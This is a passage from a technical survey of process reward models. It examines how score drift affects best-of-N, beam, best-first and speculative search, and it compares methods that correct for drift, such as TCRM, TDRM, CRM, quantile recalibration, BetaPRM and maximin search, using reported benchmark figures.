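Best-of-N and guided search use scores to rank candidates, so a fall in scores affects the result only if it changes the ranking. If a scorer lowers every prefix's score by 0.05 at each step, prefixes of the same length keep the same ranking. The ranking can change if some candidates lose more than others, or if the search compares prefixes of different lengths. A rule that compares scores with a fixed threshold is sensitive to drift even when the ranking stays the same.

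### Equal and unequal falls

Suppose prefix A scores 0.85 and prefix B scores 0.82. If both lose 0.05 at the next step, A still leads, 0.80 to 0.77. If A loses 0.10 and B loses 0.02, B leads, 0.80 to 0.75. This reversal is useful if A's new step contains an error, but harmful if the step is correct but short and the scorer gives longer steps higher scores, as the PRM that Zheng and colleagues tested did.

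Comparing prefixes of different lengths is safe only if equal scores mean equal quality at every depth. A scorer can meet this condition even if its scores drift. With eight-rollout hard labels, a perfect scorer's scores fall on average along the chain, but it still ranks prefixes of any length by their success probability $V$, because the mean label $1-(1-V)^8$ always rises with $V$. However, success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 give mean labels of 0.996 and almost exactly 1, so a little noise can reverse their order.

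A correct-so-far score can fail the condition even when it is calibrated. In the earlier example of 20-step chains with a 5% error rate, a scorer that can't detect which steps are wrong should return 0.95 after one step and 0.60 after ten. Both prefixes have the same 0.36 chance of leading to a correct answer, but a search that compares their scores will always pick the shorter one.

### Aggregation rules and chain length

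Best-of-N compares finished chains, which often differ in their number of steps. The rule for aggregating step scores determines how length affects the result. The table compares a five-step chain that scores 0.90 at every step with a twelve-step chain that scores 0.95 at every step.

| Rule | Five steps at 0.90 | Twelve steps at 0.95 | Chain chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.59 | 0.54 | short |
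| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.95 | long |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.95 | long |
| Last score | 0.90 | 0.95 | long |
| Sum | 4.50 | 11.40 | long |

Every step of the long chain scores higher than every step of the short one, but the short chain has the higher product of step scores. At 0.95 per step, the long chain would have the higher product with ten steps but not with eleven.

Multiplying the scores favours the short chain, which is right if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are. The whole chain then has a 59% chance of being correct if it is the short one and 54% if it is the long one. If each score is instead the chain's probability of success, multiplying them counts the same risk many times. A chain that stays at 0.90 for ten steps has a product of 0.35, although its chance of success is still 0.90.

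As noted earlier, a running product of scores can't rise, so a fall in it doesn't indicate a problem. A running minimum can't rise either, because each new score either lowers it or leaves it unchanged. The running mean and the last score can rise or fall.

Summing step scores favours chains with more steps, as the earlier training runs on summed scores showed. Six steps scoring 0.80 each total 4.80, which beats the 4.75 from five steps scoring 0.95 each. Summing does no harm when the prefixes have the same number of steps, because the sum and the mean then rank them identically.

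Zhang and colleagues, of the Qwen team, argue that the rule should match the labels. They recommend the product or minimum for PRMs trained on judgements of each step, and the last score for PRMs trained on rollouts, since that score already takes the whole solution into account. Their best-of-8 results support this only in part. As predicted, a PRM that they trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels did best with the last score, averaging 65.4%, against 64.9% with the minimum and 64.3% with the product. The PRM trained on human labels from PRM800K also fit the prediction, with 65.6% for the minimum and 64.7% for the last score. But the original Math-Shepherd PRM did slightly better with the minimum, and the two RLHFlow PRMs, which follow Math-Shepherd's training method, did best with the product.

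### How best-first search gets stuck

Best-first search always extends the highest-scoring prefix on its list, whatever its length. Suppose a problem takes ten steps to solve and the question alone scores 0.93. Each time the search extends a prefix, it samples three next steps, and the resulting prefixes score 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07 less than the prefix it extended.

| Expansion | Steps in the prefix extended | Its score | Scores of the new prefixes |
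|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.87, 0.85, 0.83 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.85, 0.83, 0.81 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.84, 0.82, 0.80 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.83, 0.81, 0.79 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.82, 0.80, 0.78 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.82, 0.80, 0.78 |

After seven expansions, the longest prefix has only three steps. The search keeps returning to short prefixes because each new step lowers the score by at least 0.03. The best finished chain scores 0.63, and the search has to extend every prefix that scores higher before accepting that chain, which takes 966 expansions.

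Without the common fall of 0.03, the new prefixes would score 0, 0.02 and 0.04 less than the one they extend, and the search would reach a finished chain in ten expansions. With a common fall of 0.01 per step, it would need 82 expansions, and with a fall of 0.02, it would need 326. A common fall doesn't change the ranking of prefixes at the same depth, so a beam search of width one needs ten expansions in every case.

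Noise can also make a best-first search return to earlier prefixes, so repeated backtracking does not prove that scores are drifting. Suppose there is no drift, all prefixes are equally good, and their scores differ only by independent noise. The search samples eight first steps, extends the best and gets eight new prefixes. It returns to one of the original eight if the two highest of all sixteen scores both came from that first group, which has a probability of $\frac{8}{16} \times \frac{7}{15}$, or 23%.

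### Fixed thresholds and early rejection

Speculative decoding speeds up a large language model, the target, by having a smaller draft model write text for it to check. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) replaces that check with a PRM. The draft model writes a step, and the program keeps it if the PRM's score is at least 0.7. Otherwise, the target model writes the step. With a draft model of 7 billion parameters and a target of 72 billion, this method solved 88.0% of MATH500. The target alone solved 85.6% and needed nearly 4.4 times as much computation.

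If scores fall along the chain, a fixed threshold rejects more of the later steps. Suppose the scores of draft steps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their average falls from 0.85 to 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. A threshold of 0.70 then rejects 7%, 16%, 31% and 50% of the steps. If the fall comes from the scorer's bias, the extra rejections use more compute without a matching gain in quality. If the PRM scores the whole prefix and an accepted step contains an error, rewriting only the newest step leaves the error in place. The program may then call the target model at every remaining step.

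The results by difficulty fit this pattern but don't test it. With a threshold of 0.7, a draft model of 1.5 billion parameters solved 84% of the easiest MATH500 questions without the target's help, and 19% of the hardest. Hard questions probably get lower scores from the start and take more steps, which gives the PRM more chances to reject one of them. Across all levels, the draft model solved 48% alone, and solutions averaged 18 steps. A constant rejection rate of 4% per step would also give about 48%, without any drift.

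Ordinary speculative decoding uses no reward model and accepts each token according to the probabilities that the draft and target models give it. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) measured acceptance over reasoning chains of 16,000 tokens and found that it rose with position. So if a PRM rejects more steps late in a chain, growing disagreement between the two models is probably not the reason. This evidence is indirect, because two models can agree on most tokens and still differ in the quality of their steps.

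*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding* proves that a threshold is the best rule for a given limit on use of the target model. But the threshold in the proof depends on the prefix, while the experiments use the same threshold throughout a chain. The proof therefore doesn't justify keeping the threshold constant when scores drift.

Maheswaran, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Arbitrage*, measured how often a fixed threshold leads to wasted rewrites. When the threshold sent 70% of steps to the target model, about 40% of all steps were rewritten without a better PRM score, so more than half of the rewrites brought no measured gain. The true share may be higher, because rejected drafts tend to score too low by chance, and some rewrites will therefore score higher without being better.

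An alternative is to call the target model only when its step is likely to score higher than the draft model's. Both steps follow the same prefix, so subtracting one score from the other cancels any fall they share. Running the target model to find its score would defeat the purpose of calling it selectively, so a small model is trained to predict whether the target model's step would score higher.

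*Accelerating Large Language Model Reasoning via Speculative Search* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a threshold but re-estimates it at each step from the scores of the large model's earlier steps. This threshold follows a general decline in scores with some delay. The searches ran up to 2.12 times faster than existing methods, with comparable accuracy.

A fixed threshold does more damage when rejection is final. In the example with falling averages, suppose a program checks each chain at those four points and stops any that scores below 0.7. If the noise is independent between checks, 27% of chains pass all four, compared with 76% if the average had stayed at 0.85.

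*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) uses a relative cutoff instead. The method starts more responses than the GPU has memory to finish. Whenever memory is about to run out, it scores the partial responses and stops a fixed share, such as half, starting with the lowest-scoring. A uniform shift in scores would not change which responses continue. On one GPU, the method reached rewards that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match, but the prompts were general instructions rather than maths problems.

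Fixed thresholds can also fail when scores drift upward, as they did in the worked example. The prompt asked for help hacking a bank account. A reply that refused scored 2.92 partway through and 8.19 at the end, while a harmful reply rose from −1.88 to −0.50. A fixed threshold of 3 applied partway through would have stopped both replies.

One weakness of a relative cutoff is that it removes the same share of responses whether most of them are good or bad. Drift can also still affect the choice, because Sun and colleagues rank finished responses alongside unfinished ones. If scores rise with length, a short finished response can displace a longer one that would later have scored higher. If scores fall with length, unfinished responses have the advantage.

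### Search against best-of-8 on 23 problem sets

Cinquin and colleagues compared search methods with best-of-8 on 23 sets of maths problems. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer throughout. The table uses "greedy search" to mean beam search with a width of one. Monte Carlo tree search extends a prefix, has the policy finish the chain, and uses the scores of finished chains to decide where to explore next.

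| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) | Chains finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, last score | 72.7% | 82 | 98.2% |
| Majority vote of eight | 71.4% | 82 | 98.2% |
| Greedy search, six candidates | 71.6% | 56 | 97.9% |
| Beam search, latest score | 71.8% | 202 | 98.7% |
| Beam search, cumulative score | 71.9% | 210 | 96.5% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 | 97.8% |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 | 52.7% |
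| Best-first search with depth correction | 48.1% | 680 | 57.1% |

No search method beat best-of-8 on average. The differences from beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not statistically significant, but beam search generated about 2.5 times as many tokens as best-of-8, and Monte Carlo tree search about 11 times as many. Greedy search used less compute than best-of-8 but was 1.1 points less accurate. Sampling 20 candidates per step instead of six did not improve greedy search.

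One unusual result lowers the average for Monte Carlo tree search. It scored 31.7% on MMLU STEM, a set of science and maths questions on which best-of-8 scored 74.0%. On the other 22 sets, tree search averaged 73.0% and best-of-8 averaged 72.6%. Tree search may therefore match or slightly outperform best-of-8, but it requires a great deal of computation.

Best-first search failed mainly because it often didn't finish. It reached an answer in only 52.7% of cases, and the unfinished cases more than explain its 27-point deficit. If both averages weight the problem sets the same way, about 87% of its finished chains were correct, though these probably came from easier problems. Its chains averaged 5.3 steps, compared with 9.7 for best-of-8, even though it generated many tokens.

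A search that keeps returning to short prefixes would produce this pattern, and falling scores could plausibly cause those returns. But Cinquin and colleagues don't compare average scores across depths, and noise could have a similar effect. The GSM8K result suggests that very small score differences can be enough to send the search back. Best-first search solved 46.3% of these grade-school problems, while best-of-8 solved 96.4%. Most prefixes on such easy problems are probably good and score close to 1, so a slight fall or a little noise could make a short prefix the highest-scoring candidate again.

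The depth correction was meant to favour longer prefixes, but the published formula favours shorter ones. It multiplies the PRM's score by $M - d$, where $M$ is the maximum depth and $d$ is the depth of the prefix. With $M = 20$, a score of 0.9 becomes 16.2 at depth 2 and 9.9 at depth 9. The corrected search finished slightly more chains, so the program may have used a different formula. The gain from 46.0% to 48.1% is therefore weak evidence that correcting for depth works.

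Cinquin and colleagues also tried six aggregation rules on the same best-of-8 samples and measured how strongly each rule's score correlated with whether the answer was correct.

| Rule | Accuracy | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Last score | 72.7% | 0.557 |
| Minimum | 72.2% | 0.575 |
| Mean | 72.1% | 0.550 |
| Product | 72.0% | 0.533 |
| Maximum | 68.8% | 0.209 |
| Sum | 67.6% | 0.024 |

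The first four rules did not differ significantly in accuracy. The sum was clearly worse and had almost no correlation with correctness, probably because it mostly measures length. Beam search with cumulative scores did not have this problem, as expected when the prefixes have the same number of steps.

The order of the leading rules is not reliable. Zhang and colleagues tested the same policy and PRM as Cinquin and colleagues, with eight samples per problem, and six of their seven benchmarks are among Cinquin and colleagues' 23. The product beat the last score on all six shared benchmarks in Zhang and colleagues' results, but on none of them in Cinquin and colleagues'. This consistent reversal suggests that the two teams sampled or scored the solutions differently, so developers should test these rules on their own systems.

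The correlation between the PRM's scores and a correct answer was about 0.5 near the end of the chain and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues think the PRM is less reliable on early steps, and suggest that its training did not assign credit to individual steps properly.

Some of that difference would appear even with a perfect scorer. If the score equals the success probability $V$, its correlation with the outcome $z$ is the standard deviation of $V$ divided by that of $z$. In the earlier two-step problem, the correlation is 0.61 after the first step and 1 at the end. The chains also averaged only 9.7 steps, so the measurement ten steps from the end covers only the longer ones, which probably come from harder problems. The value of 0.5 near the end is stronger evidence against the PRM, because a perfect scorer would come close to 1 there. Like the earlier correlations for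 partial responses, neither figure measures drift.

The correlations were higher on GSM8K and MATH, the two sets that Cinquin and colleagues count as familiar to the PRM. Counting back from the final step, this advantage disappeared about 30 steps before the end, where the correlations for familiar and unfamiliar problems were similarly low. For the last score, the correlation was 0.71 on MATH, 0.56 on GSM8K, and between 0.14 and 0.70 on the other sets. The lowest value may partly reflect the benchmark, where at least one of the eight answers was correct for 63.1% of problems and best-of-8 already solved 61.7%, so the PRM had little room to help.

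### Where step-guided search helps

Other experiments have found clear gains from choosing steps with a PRM. Zhang and colleagues ran a greedy search with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose policy, and chose among eight candidates at each step. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding* tests beam search with a maths policy of 1.5 billion parameters. The next table compares these results with those of Cinquin and colleagues, as percentages of problems solved.

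| Policy and test | Single answer | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Step-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, seven sets | 57.4 | 62.5 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | 73.8 | 79.0 | 82.2 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 23 sets | not reported | 71.4 | 72.7 | 71.9 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what search is compared with. Search beat a single answer by 9.2 points in the first row and 4.4 in the second, and Dalal and colleagues also reported gains from PRM-guided beam search over a single answer. Search was level with best-of-N in the first row and behind it in the other two. The second-row comparison is unfair because best-of-N used a larger PRM, but a majority vote of 16 answers, which needs no PRM, also did slightly better than search there.

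The results also depend on the scorer. In the first row, the search reached 66.6% with Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter PRM, 63.5% with their 7-billion-parameter PRM and 62.2% with Skywork's PRM. A better scorer made much more difference on the broader science questions than on competition maths. On MMLU STEM, the search scored 75.3%, 69.6% and 60.1% with the three PRMs, compared with 57.1% for a single answer. On MATH, the three results were within 2.1 points of one another.

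The policy may also explain part of the difference. A single answer from Qwen2.5-7B was right 57.4% of the time, but at least one of eight answers was right 72.8% of the time, so a good scorer could improve accuracy considerably by choosing among them. Zhang and colleagues chose this policy for the search because its outputs are more varied than their maths model's. The results in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* also depended on the policy.

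In the greedy searches, all the candidates at each step extend the same prefix, and beam search mostly compares prefixes with the same number of steps. A fall in score that all candidates share can't change which ones are chosen. The gains are therefore evidence that PRMs can rank steps usefully at a given depth, but they don't show that a score of 0.8 means the same after two steps as after nine.

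## Scorers and search rules that correct for drift

A remedy for drift can change the quantity a scorer learns, correct the scorer's bias, estimate its noise, or change how a search uses its scores. Making one of these changes often leaves other sources of error in place. For example, a recalibrated scorer's scores can be right on average but still too high on the prefixes that a search keeps.

### Training prefix scores to predict the final score

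An ordinary reward model learns only from finished responses, so its scores for prefixes have no defined target. Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), which Nikulkov developed at Meta and published in April 2026, supplies one. It adds two losses to the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Let $r_k$ be the score after $k$ tokens and $r_K$ the score of the finished response:

$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k<K}\left(r_k - \bar r_K\right)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(r_{k-1} - \bar r_k\right)^2.$$

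A bar marks a number that training treats as fixed. The losses therefore only pull earlier scores towards later ones, which protects the accuracy of the final score.

The lookahead loss has a conditional expectation as its minimiser because it is a squared error. If a prefix gets the score $f$, its expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r_K - f)^2 \mid \text{prefix}\right] = \mathrm{Var}(r_K \mid \text{prefix}) + \left(\mathbb{E}[r_K \mid \text{prefix}] - f\right)^2.$$

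Only the last term depends on $f$, and it is zero when $f$ is the expected final score. A prefix that leads to a final score of 4 three times out of four and 0 otherwise should get a 3. The smoothness loss leads to the same answer by working backwards from the final score. The model learns to give the last prefix the expected final score, the prefix before it the expected value of that score, and so on to the start. A model that minimised either loss exactly would have no drift on text like its training data. If training could adjust both scores in each smoothness gap, a score would settle halfway between the previous score and the expected next one, and would no longer predict the final score.

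Nikulkov tested the method on pairs of responses from a general preference dataset. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model picked the preferred response.

| Starting model | First halves, ordinary | First halves, TCRM | Full responses, ordinary | Full responses, TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0 | 63.5 | 83.9 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3 | 57.6 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.4 | 78.1 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
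| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 | 74.3 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.1 | 88.7 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 84.7 | 92.6 | 92.5 |

The paper's headline result is a rise from 50% to as much as 88.9%, but the model that reached 88.9% started from 60.1%. The gain is still large for most models, with almost no loss on full responses. The implicit rewards of Yuan and colleagues did better than TCRM on first halves for three of the seven models (Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B and 8B), but scored 6 to 11 points lower on full responses for all seven.

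Accuracy on pairs doesn't measure drift, so Nikulkov also compared prefix scores with final scores. Preferred responses start with scores below their final ones and rejected responses start above theirs, and both gaps close as the response grows. A perfect predictor would show the same pattern, because scores rise among successful chains and fall among failing ones. The correlation between the current score and its remaining change is more informative. It is positive, so high-scoring prefixes tend to end higher still and low-scoring ones lower, which means the prefix scores are not extreme enough. Noise would produce a negative correlation, so on ordinary text this model's high scores don't seem to be mostly luck. The score also often jumps at the token that ends the response.

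TCRM's target is the model's own final score, so if that score overrates confident wording, TCRM will also overrate every prefix that leads to it. Unfamiliar text also remains a problem. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the first error in a maths solution, a TCRM trained on general preferences averaged 23.7 and one trained on maths outcomes averaged 44.9. The implicit rewards averaged 43.2, and a Qwen PRM of similar size, trained on step labels, averaged 73.5. The method's best-supported practical benefit is in reinforcement learning with PPO, an algorithm that normally trains a separate model to predict the final reward from each prefix. Using a frozen TCRM as both this model and the reward model cut peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19%, with comparable results.

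### Temporal-difference targets with shaped rewards

TDRM, the scorer with the flatter average curve described earlier, also trains each score on later ones. For a lookahead of $n$ steps, Zhang and colleagues set the target to

$$\tilde v_t = \min\left\{1,\ \max\left\{0,\ \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k \rho_{t+k} + \gamma^n s(h_{t+n})\right\}\right\},$$

where $\rho$ is a reward for each step and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. If $\rho$ were zero until the final answer and equal to the outcome there, and $\gamma$ were 1, the target would be the success probability. A smaller $\gamma$ would introduce drift of its own. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a chain that is certain to succeed would score 0.35 ten steps before the end and climb to 1.

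TDRM's rewards depend on whether a step is correct and how long it is, ranging from 1 to 2 for correct steps and from −10 to 0 for wrong ones. The paper's text gives the extreme values to the longest steps, but its formula gives them to the shortest. Either way, a correct step's one-step target is at least 1 before clipping, so it is always exactly 1 afterwards. A wrong step's target can exceed 0 only if its length falls in the fifth of the range that is penalised least. With these constants, the one-step target is close to an ordinary correct-or-wrong label and depends little on later scores. Later steps matter more with a longer lookahead, because a wrong step soon after a correct one can pull the correct step's target down to 0. The released code may differ from the published formula, but nothing published supports reading a TDRM score as a success probability.

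The gains in selection are modest. Choosing among 1,024 solutions to each MATH500 problem, TDRM reached 58.4%, an ordinary PRM 56.2% and an ORM 54.8%. The "up to 6.6%" in the paper's abstract is the relative gain over the ORM. Changing the lookahead from one step to two or three lowered TDRM's result to 56.2% or 56.8%, so the choice of $n$ mattered about as much as the choice of method. With a Llama model and 128 solutions, the ordinary PRM beat TDRM, 44.4% to 43.2%. Smoother scores also don't stop a search from keeping prefixes that the scorer overrates.

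### Tying the steps to the outcome

Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM) is the scorer described earlier whose score is a product, $S(t) = \prod_{k\le t}(1-h(k))$, where $h(k)$ is the chance that step $k$ introduces the first error. Zhang and colleagues, a different team, train it with one loss for chains that end correctly and two for chains that first go wrong at step $z$:

$$L_{\text{correct}} = -\log S(T), \qquad L_{\text{wrong}} = -\log\left(1 - S(T)\right) - \log\Big[h(z)\prod_{k<z}(1-h(k))\Big].$$

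$L_{\text{correct}}$ and the last term of $L_{\text{wrong}}$, written out as sums, are the ordinary cross-entropy on step labels up to the first error. The new term is $-\log(1-S(T))$, which pushes the whole product $S(T)$ towards zero when the answer is wrong.

To separate the two kinds of supervision, Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation that kept all the outcome labels and varied how many failed chains also had the first error's location labelled. The table gives best-of-N accuracy on MATH500 with a 3-billion-parameter scorer.

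| Chains with a located error | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 41.6 | 38.2 |
| 10% | 52.4 | 50.6 | 47.6 |
| All | 53.0 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Ordinary PRM, for comparison | 54.2 | 55.2 | 54.6 |

With outcome labels alone, results got steadily worse as the number of candidates grew, which is the pattern of over-optimisation. Tying the product to the outcome is therefore not enough to protect the scorer. Most of the benefit comes from learning the location of the first error, which an ordinary PRM also does. CRM beats the ordinary PRM by about two points at N = 128 but does worse at N = 8.

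Zhang and colleagues also pooled the solutions to different questions and ranked them by score. CRM concentrated the correct ones near the top better than the other scorers. This makes sense for finished chains, where $S(T)$ estimates the chance that the answer is right whatever the question. They extend the claim to every step, but it fails there because CRM is designed so that $S(t)$ can only fall, which favours shorter prefixes. To compare prefixes of different lengths, a search would have to multiply $S(t)$ by the chance of completing the remaining steps without error, which CRM doesn't estimate.

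Beam search mostly avoids the problem because it compares prefixes at the same step. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 100 samples, CRM reached 64.1% on MATH500, compared with 60.1% for the ordinary PRM. In reinforcement learning, the reward for each step is $\log(1-h(t))$, which is never positive, so padding a solution can't raise its total. Training on these rewards, without any known answers, brought the same policy to 77.8% on MATH500. Training on an ordinary PRM reached 71.6% and ended in long, repetitive outputs, while training on checked answers alone reached 76.2%. Because every additional step lowers the total reward slightly, the policy may learn to skip steps it needs.

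### Recalibrating an existing scorer

Recalibration keeps the PRM and corrects its bias. *Know What You Don't Know* samples chains from a given policy on 500 training questions and measures the success rate $\tilde p$ of each prefix with rollouts. It then replaces the PRM's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of that rate. For the quantile at level $\beta$, the loss on a prediction $q$ is

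$$\beta\max(0,\ \tilde p - q) + (1-\beta)\max(0,\ q - \tilde p).$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss for guessing too high is nine times the loss for guessing too low by the same amount. The average loss is smallest when 10% of the measured rates lie below $q$, so $q$ acts as a cautious lower estimate.

The procedure reduced the PRM's calibration error for all six policies tested. The error fell from 0.279 to 0.094 for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, and from 0.508 to 0.069 for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME. The AIME figures look better than they are, because the policies solve so few of these problems that a scorer could get a low error by always predicting a small number. When every score range gets equal weight, the error on AIME is still 0.13 to 0.40 after recalibration, so the occasional high score remains unreliable.

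Calibration over a mixed set of prefixes doesn't rule out drift either, because a scorer could overestimate early prefixes and underestimate late ones by the same amount. The choice of quantile also matters, because the martingale result is about averages. Suppose 60% of the prefixes that the scorer can't tell apart have a success probability of 0.9, the other 40% have 0, and the next step reveals which group a prefix belongs to.

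| Number used as the score | Before the step | Average after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 10% quantile | 0.00 | 0.54 |

All three scorers are perfect, yet the median falls and the cautious estimate rises. The mean is the better choice for a developer who wants a score without drift.

The cautious estimate is useful for deciding how many solutions to sample. If each one succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for a chance $C$ of at least one success is

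$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up. For $C = 0.99$, that is 2 samples at $p = 0.9$, 7 at $p = 0.5$ and 90 at $p = 0.05$. The next table gives accuracy on MATH500 with a limit of 64 samples, with the 10% quantile setting the recalibrated budget. The original PRM chose the answer in every case.

| Policy | One sample | Always 64 | Budget from original PRM | Budget from recalibrated PRM | Share of 64 used |
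|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 36% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 34% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 31% |

With the original PRM, the budget is almost always a single sample. The recalibrated PRM saves 36% to 77% of the samples for a loss of 0.7 to 2.2 points, but on AIME it used at least 91% of the limit and so saved little. These budgets are probably larger than necessary, because success rates measured from eight rollouts are noisy. For a prefix with a true success probability of exactly 0.5, the 10% quantile of the measured rate is 0.25.

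The same rule gave a surprising result when applied to beam search with the R1 models. When the recalibrated PRM limited the number of continuations, R1-Llama-8B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 70.2% to 85.4% with 40% of the generations. The wide search was evidently lowering accuracy. Over-optimisation could explain this, but the experiment doesn't test for it.

Fitting each quantile separately can produce contradictions, such as a 70% quantile below the 60% one. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, learn all the quantiles together with conditional optimal transport. A network takes the PRM's internal representation of the prefix and maps the original scores onto the distribution of measured success rates. The network's form guarantees that the map never decreases, so the quantiles can't cross, and a developer can use any quantile level without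 retraining. With R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, when budgets were set from levels above 0.8, accuracy dropped sharply under quantile regression and more gently under optimal transport. Ma and colleagues report better calibration only for PRMs that already rank prefixes reliably. Both methods need new rollouts for each new policy.

### Why calibration doesn't remove selection inflation

A recalibration that applies the same increasing function to every score can't change which candidate scores highest, and it may not make that candidate's score accurate.

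Suppose the eight candidates for any one problem share the same true value, and that this value varies between problems around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each raw score adds independent noise with the same standard deviation. Moving every raw score halfway towards 0.5 calibrates the scores, so that candidates with a given score have that true value on average. The highest of the eight calibrated scores still averages 0.57, while the true value averages 0.50, so calibration reduces the inflation from 0.14 to 0.07.

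Inflation remains because the correction treats each candidate alone and ignores the information the other seven scores carry about the value they share. If the eight true values were independent, the winner's calibrated score would be right on average. But candidates in a search usually share a question and often most of their steps, so they are closer to the case where all eight have the same true value. Removing the inflation requires estimating how much of the difference between their scores is noise.

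### Scorers that estimate their own reliability

BetaPRM, which Li and colleagues published in 2026, estimates the noise as well as the value. For each prefix it predicts a mean success probability $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which together define a Beta distribution over the true success probability. The training label is the number of successes $K$ in 16 rollouts. An ordinary PRM would try to match $K/16$, but BetaPRM learns to give the observed count a high probability, allowing for the randomness of the rollouts. The uncertainty in the score is

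$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

For $\mu = 0.7$, $\sigma$ is 0.20 when $\kappa = 4$ and 0.07 when $\kappa = 40$. To choose among finished solutions, Li and colleagues average the step scores and subtract a penalty for each step whose $\sigma$ exceeds a threshold. On four sets of maths problems with images, this method beat an ordinary PRM in best-of-16 by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the starting model. The two were about equally good at detecting wrong steps.

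If $\mu$ were the exact expected value of each prefix, the prefix with the highest $\mu$ would be the best choice however uncertain it was, and penalising uncertainty would only make the choice worse. A penalty helps if the uncertain high scores are too high, as selection inflation would make them. The comparison between BetaPRM and the ordinary PRM can't confirm this, because the two differ in training as well as in selection rule.

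The reliability estimate can also guide a search. Li and colleagues generate solutions in batches and stop once the top solution's cautious score exceeds every other solution's optimistic score. Otherwise, they take the most promising of the other solutions, cut it off at its first doubtful step and sample new continuations from there. Compared with always sampling 16 solutions, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points. Without early stopping, the same procedure never did better than the fixed 16 and usually did slightly worse. Li and colleagues think additional candidates make an imperfect scorer more likely to choose wrongly, which is consistent with score inflation growing as the number of candidates increases.

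BetaPRM's remaining weakness is that it can give wrong scores with high confidence if the rollouts consistently favour a type of step or if a new policy writes unfamiliar text.

### Keeping a varied set of prefixes

Joo and Klabjan leave the scorer alone and change the selection rule. Their maximin search assumes that similar prefixes have similar errors, and chooses the set of $m$ prefixes whose total value would be highest if those errors were as unfavourable as possible. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the search keeps prefix $i$ and 0 if not. The objective is

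$$\max_q\ \sum_i s_i q_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} q_i q_j K_{ij}}, \qquad \sum_i q_i = m.$$

$K_{ij}$ measures how similar two prefixes are, from 0 to 1, using the PRM's internal representations, and $B$ limits the size of the errors. $B$ times the square root is the largest total error the kept set could have under the assumption.

Suppose three prefixes have invented scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80, with $m = 2$ and $B = 0.3$. The first two are near copies, with a similarity of 0.9, and the third has a similarity of 0.1 to each. Keeping the first two gives $1.78 - 0.3\sqrt{3.8} = 1.20$, while keeping the first and third gives $1.70 - 0.3\sqrt{2.2} = 1.26$. The search therefore keeps the first and third, accepting a total score 0.08 lower in exchange for variety. Favouring variety addresses the failure that Yu and colleagues' experiment pointed to, in which nearly random draws kept a valid prefix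 more often than the ranking did.

The tests used two small policies and a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM from Skywork. With a budget of $N$ chains, each search kept $N/4$ at every step and sampled four continuations of each. The table lists accuracy first for ordinary PRM-guided beam search, then for maximin search.

| Policy | N | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 87.4 → 88.9 | 72.4 → 76.8 | 8.9 → 16.7 | 13.3 → 15.6 |
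| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 87.5 → 89.3 | 76.6 → 78.8 | 15.6 → 16.7 | 17.8 → 17.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 16 | 88.9 → 89.8 | 63.2 → 63.8 | 4.4 → 8.9 | 2.2 → 2.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64 | 91.4 → 91.2 | 66.4 → 70.2 | 7.8 → 8.9 | 6.7 → 7.8 |

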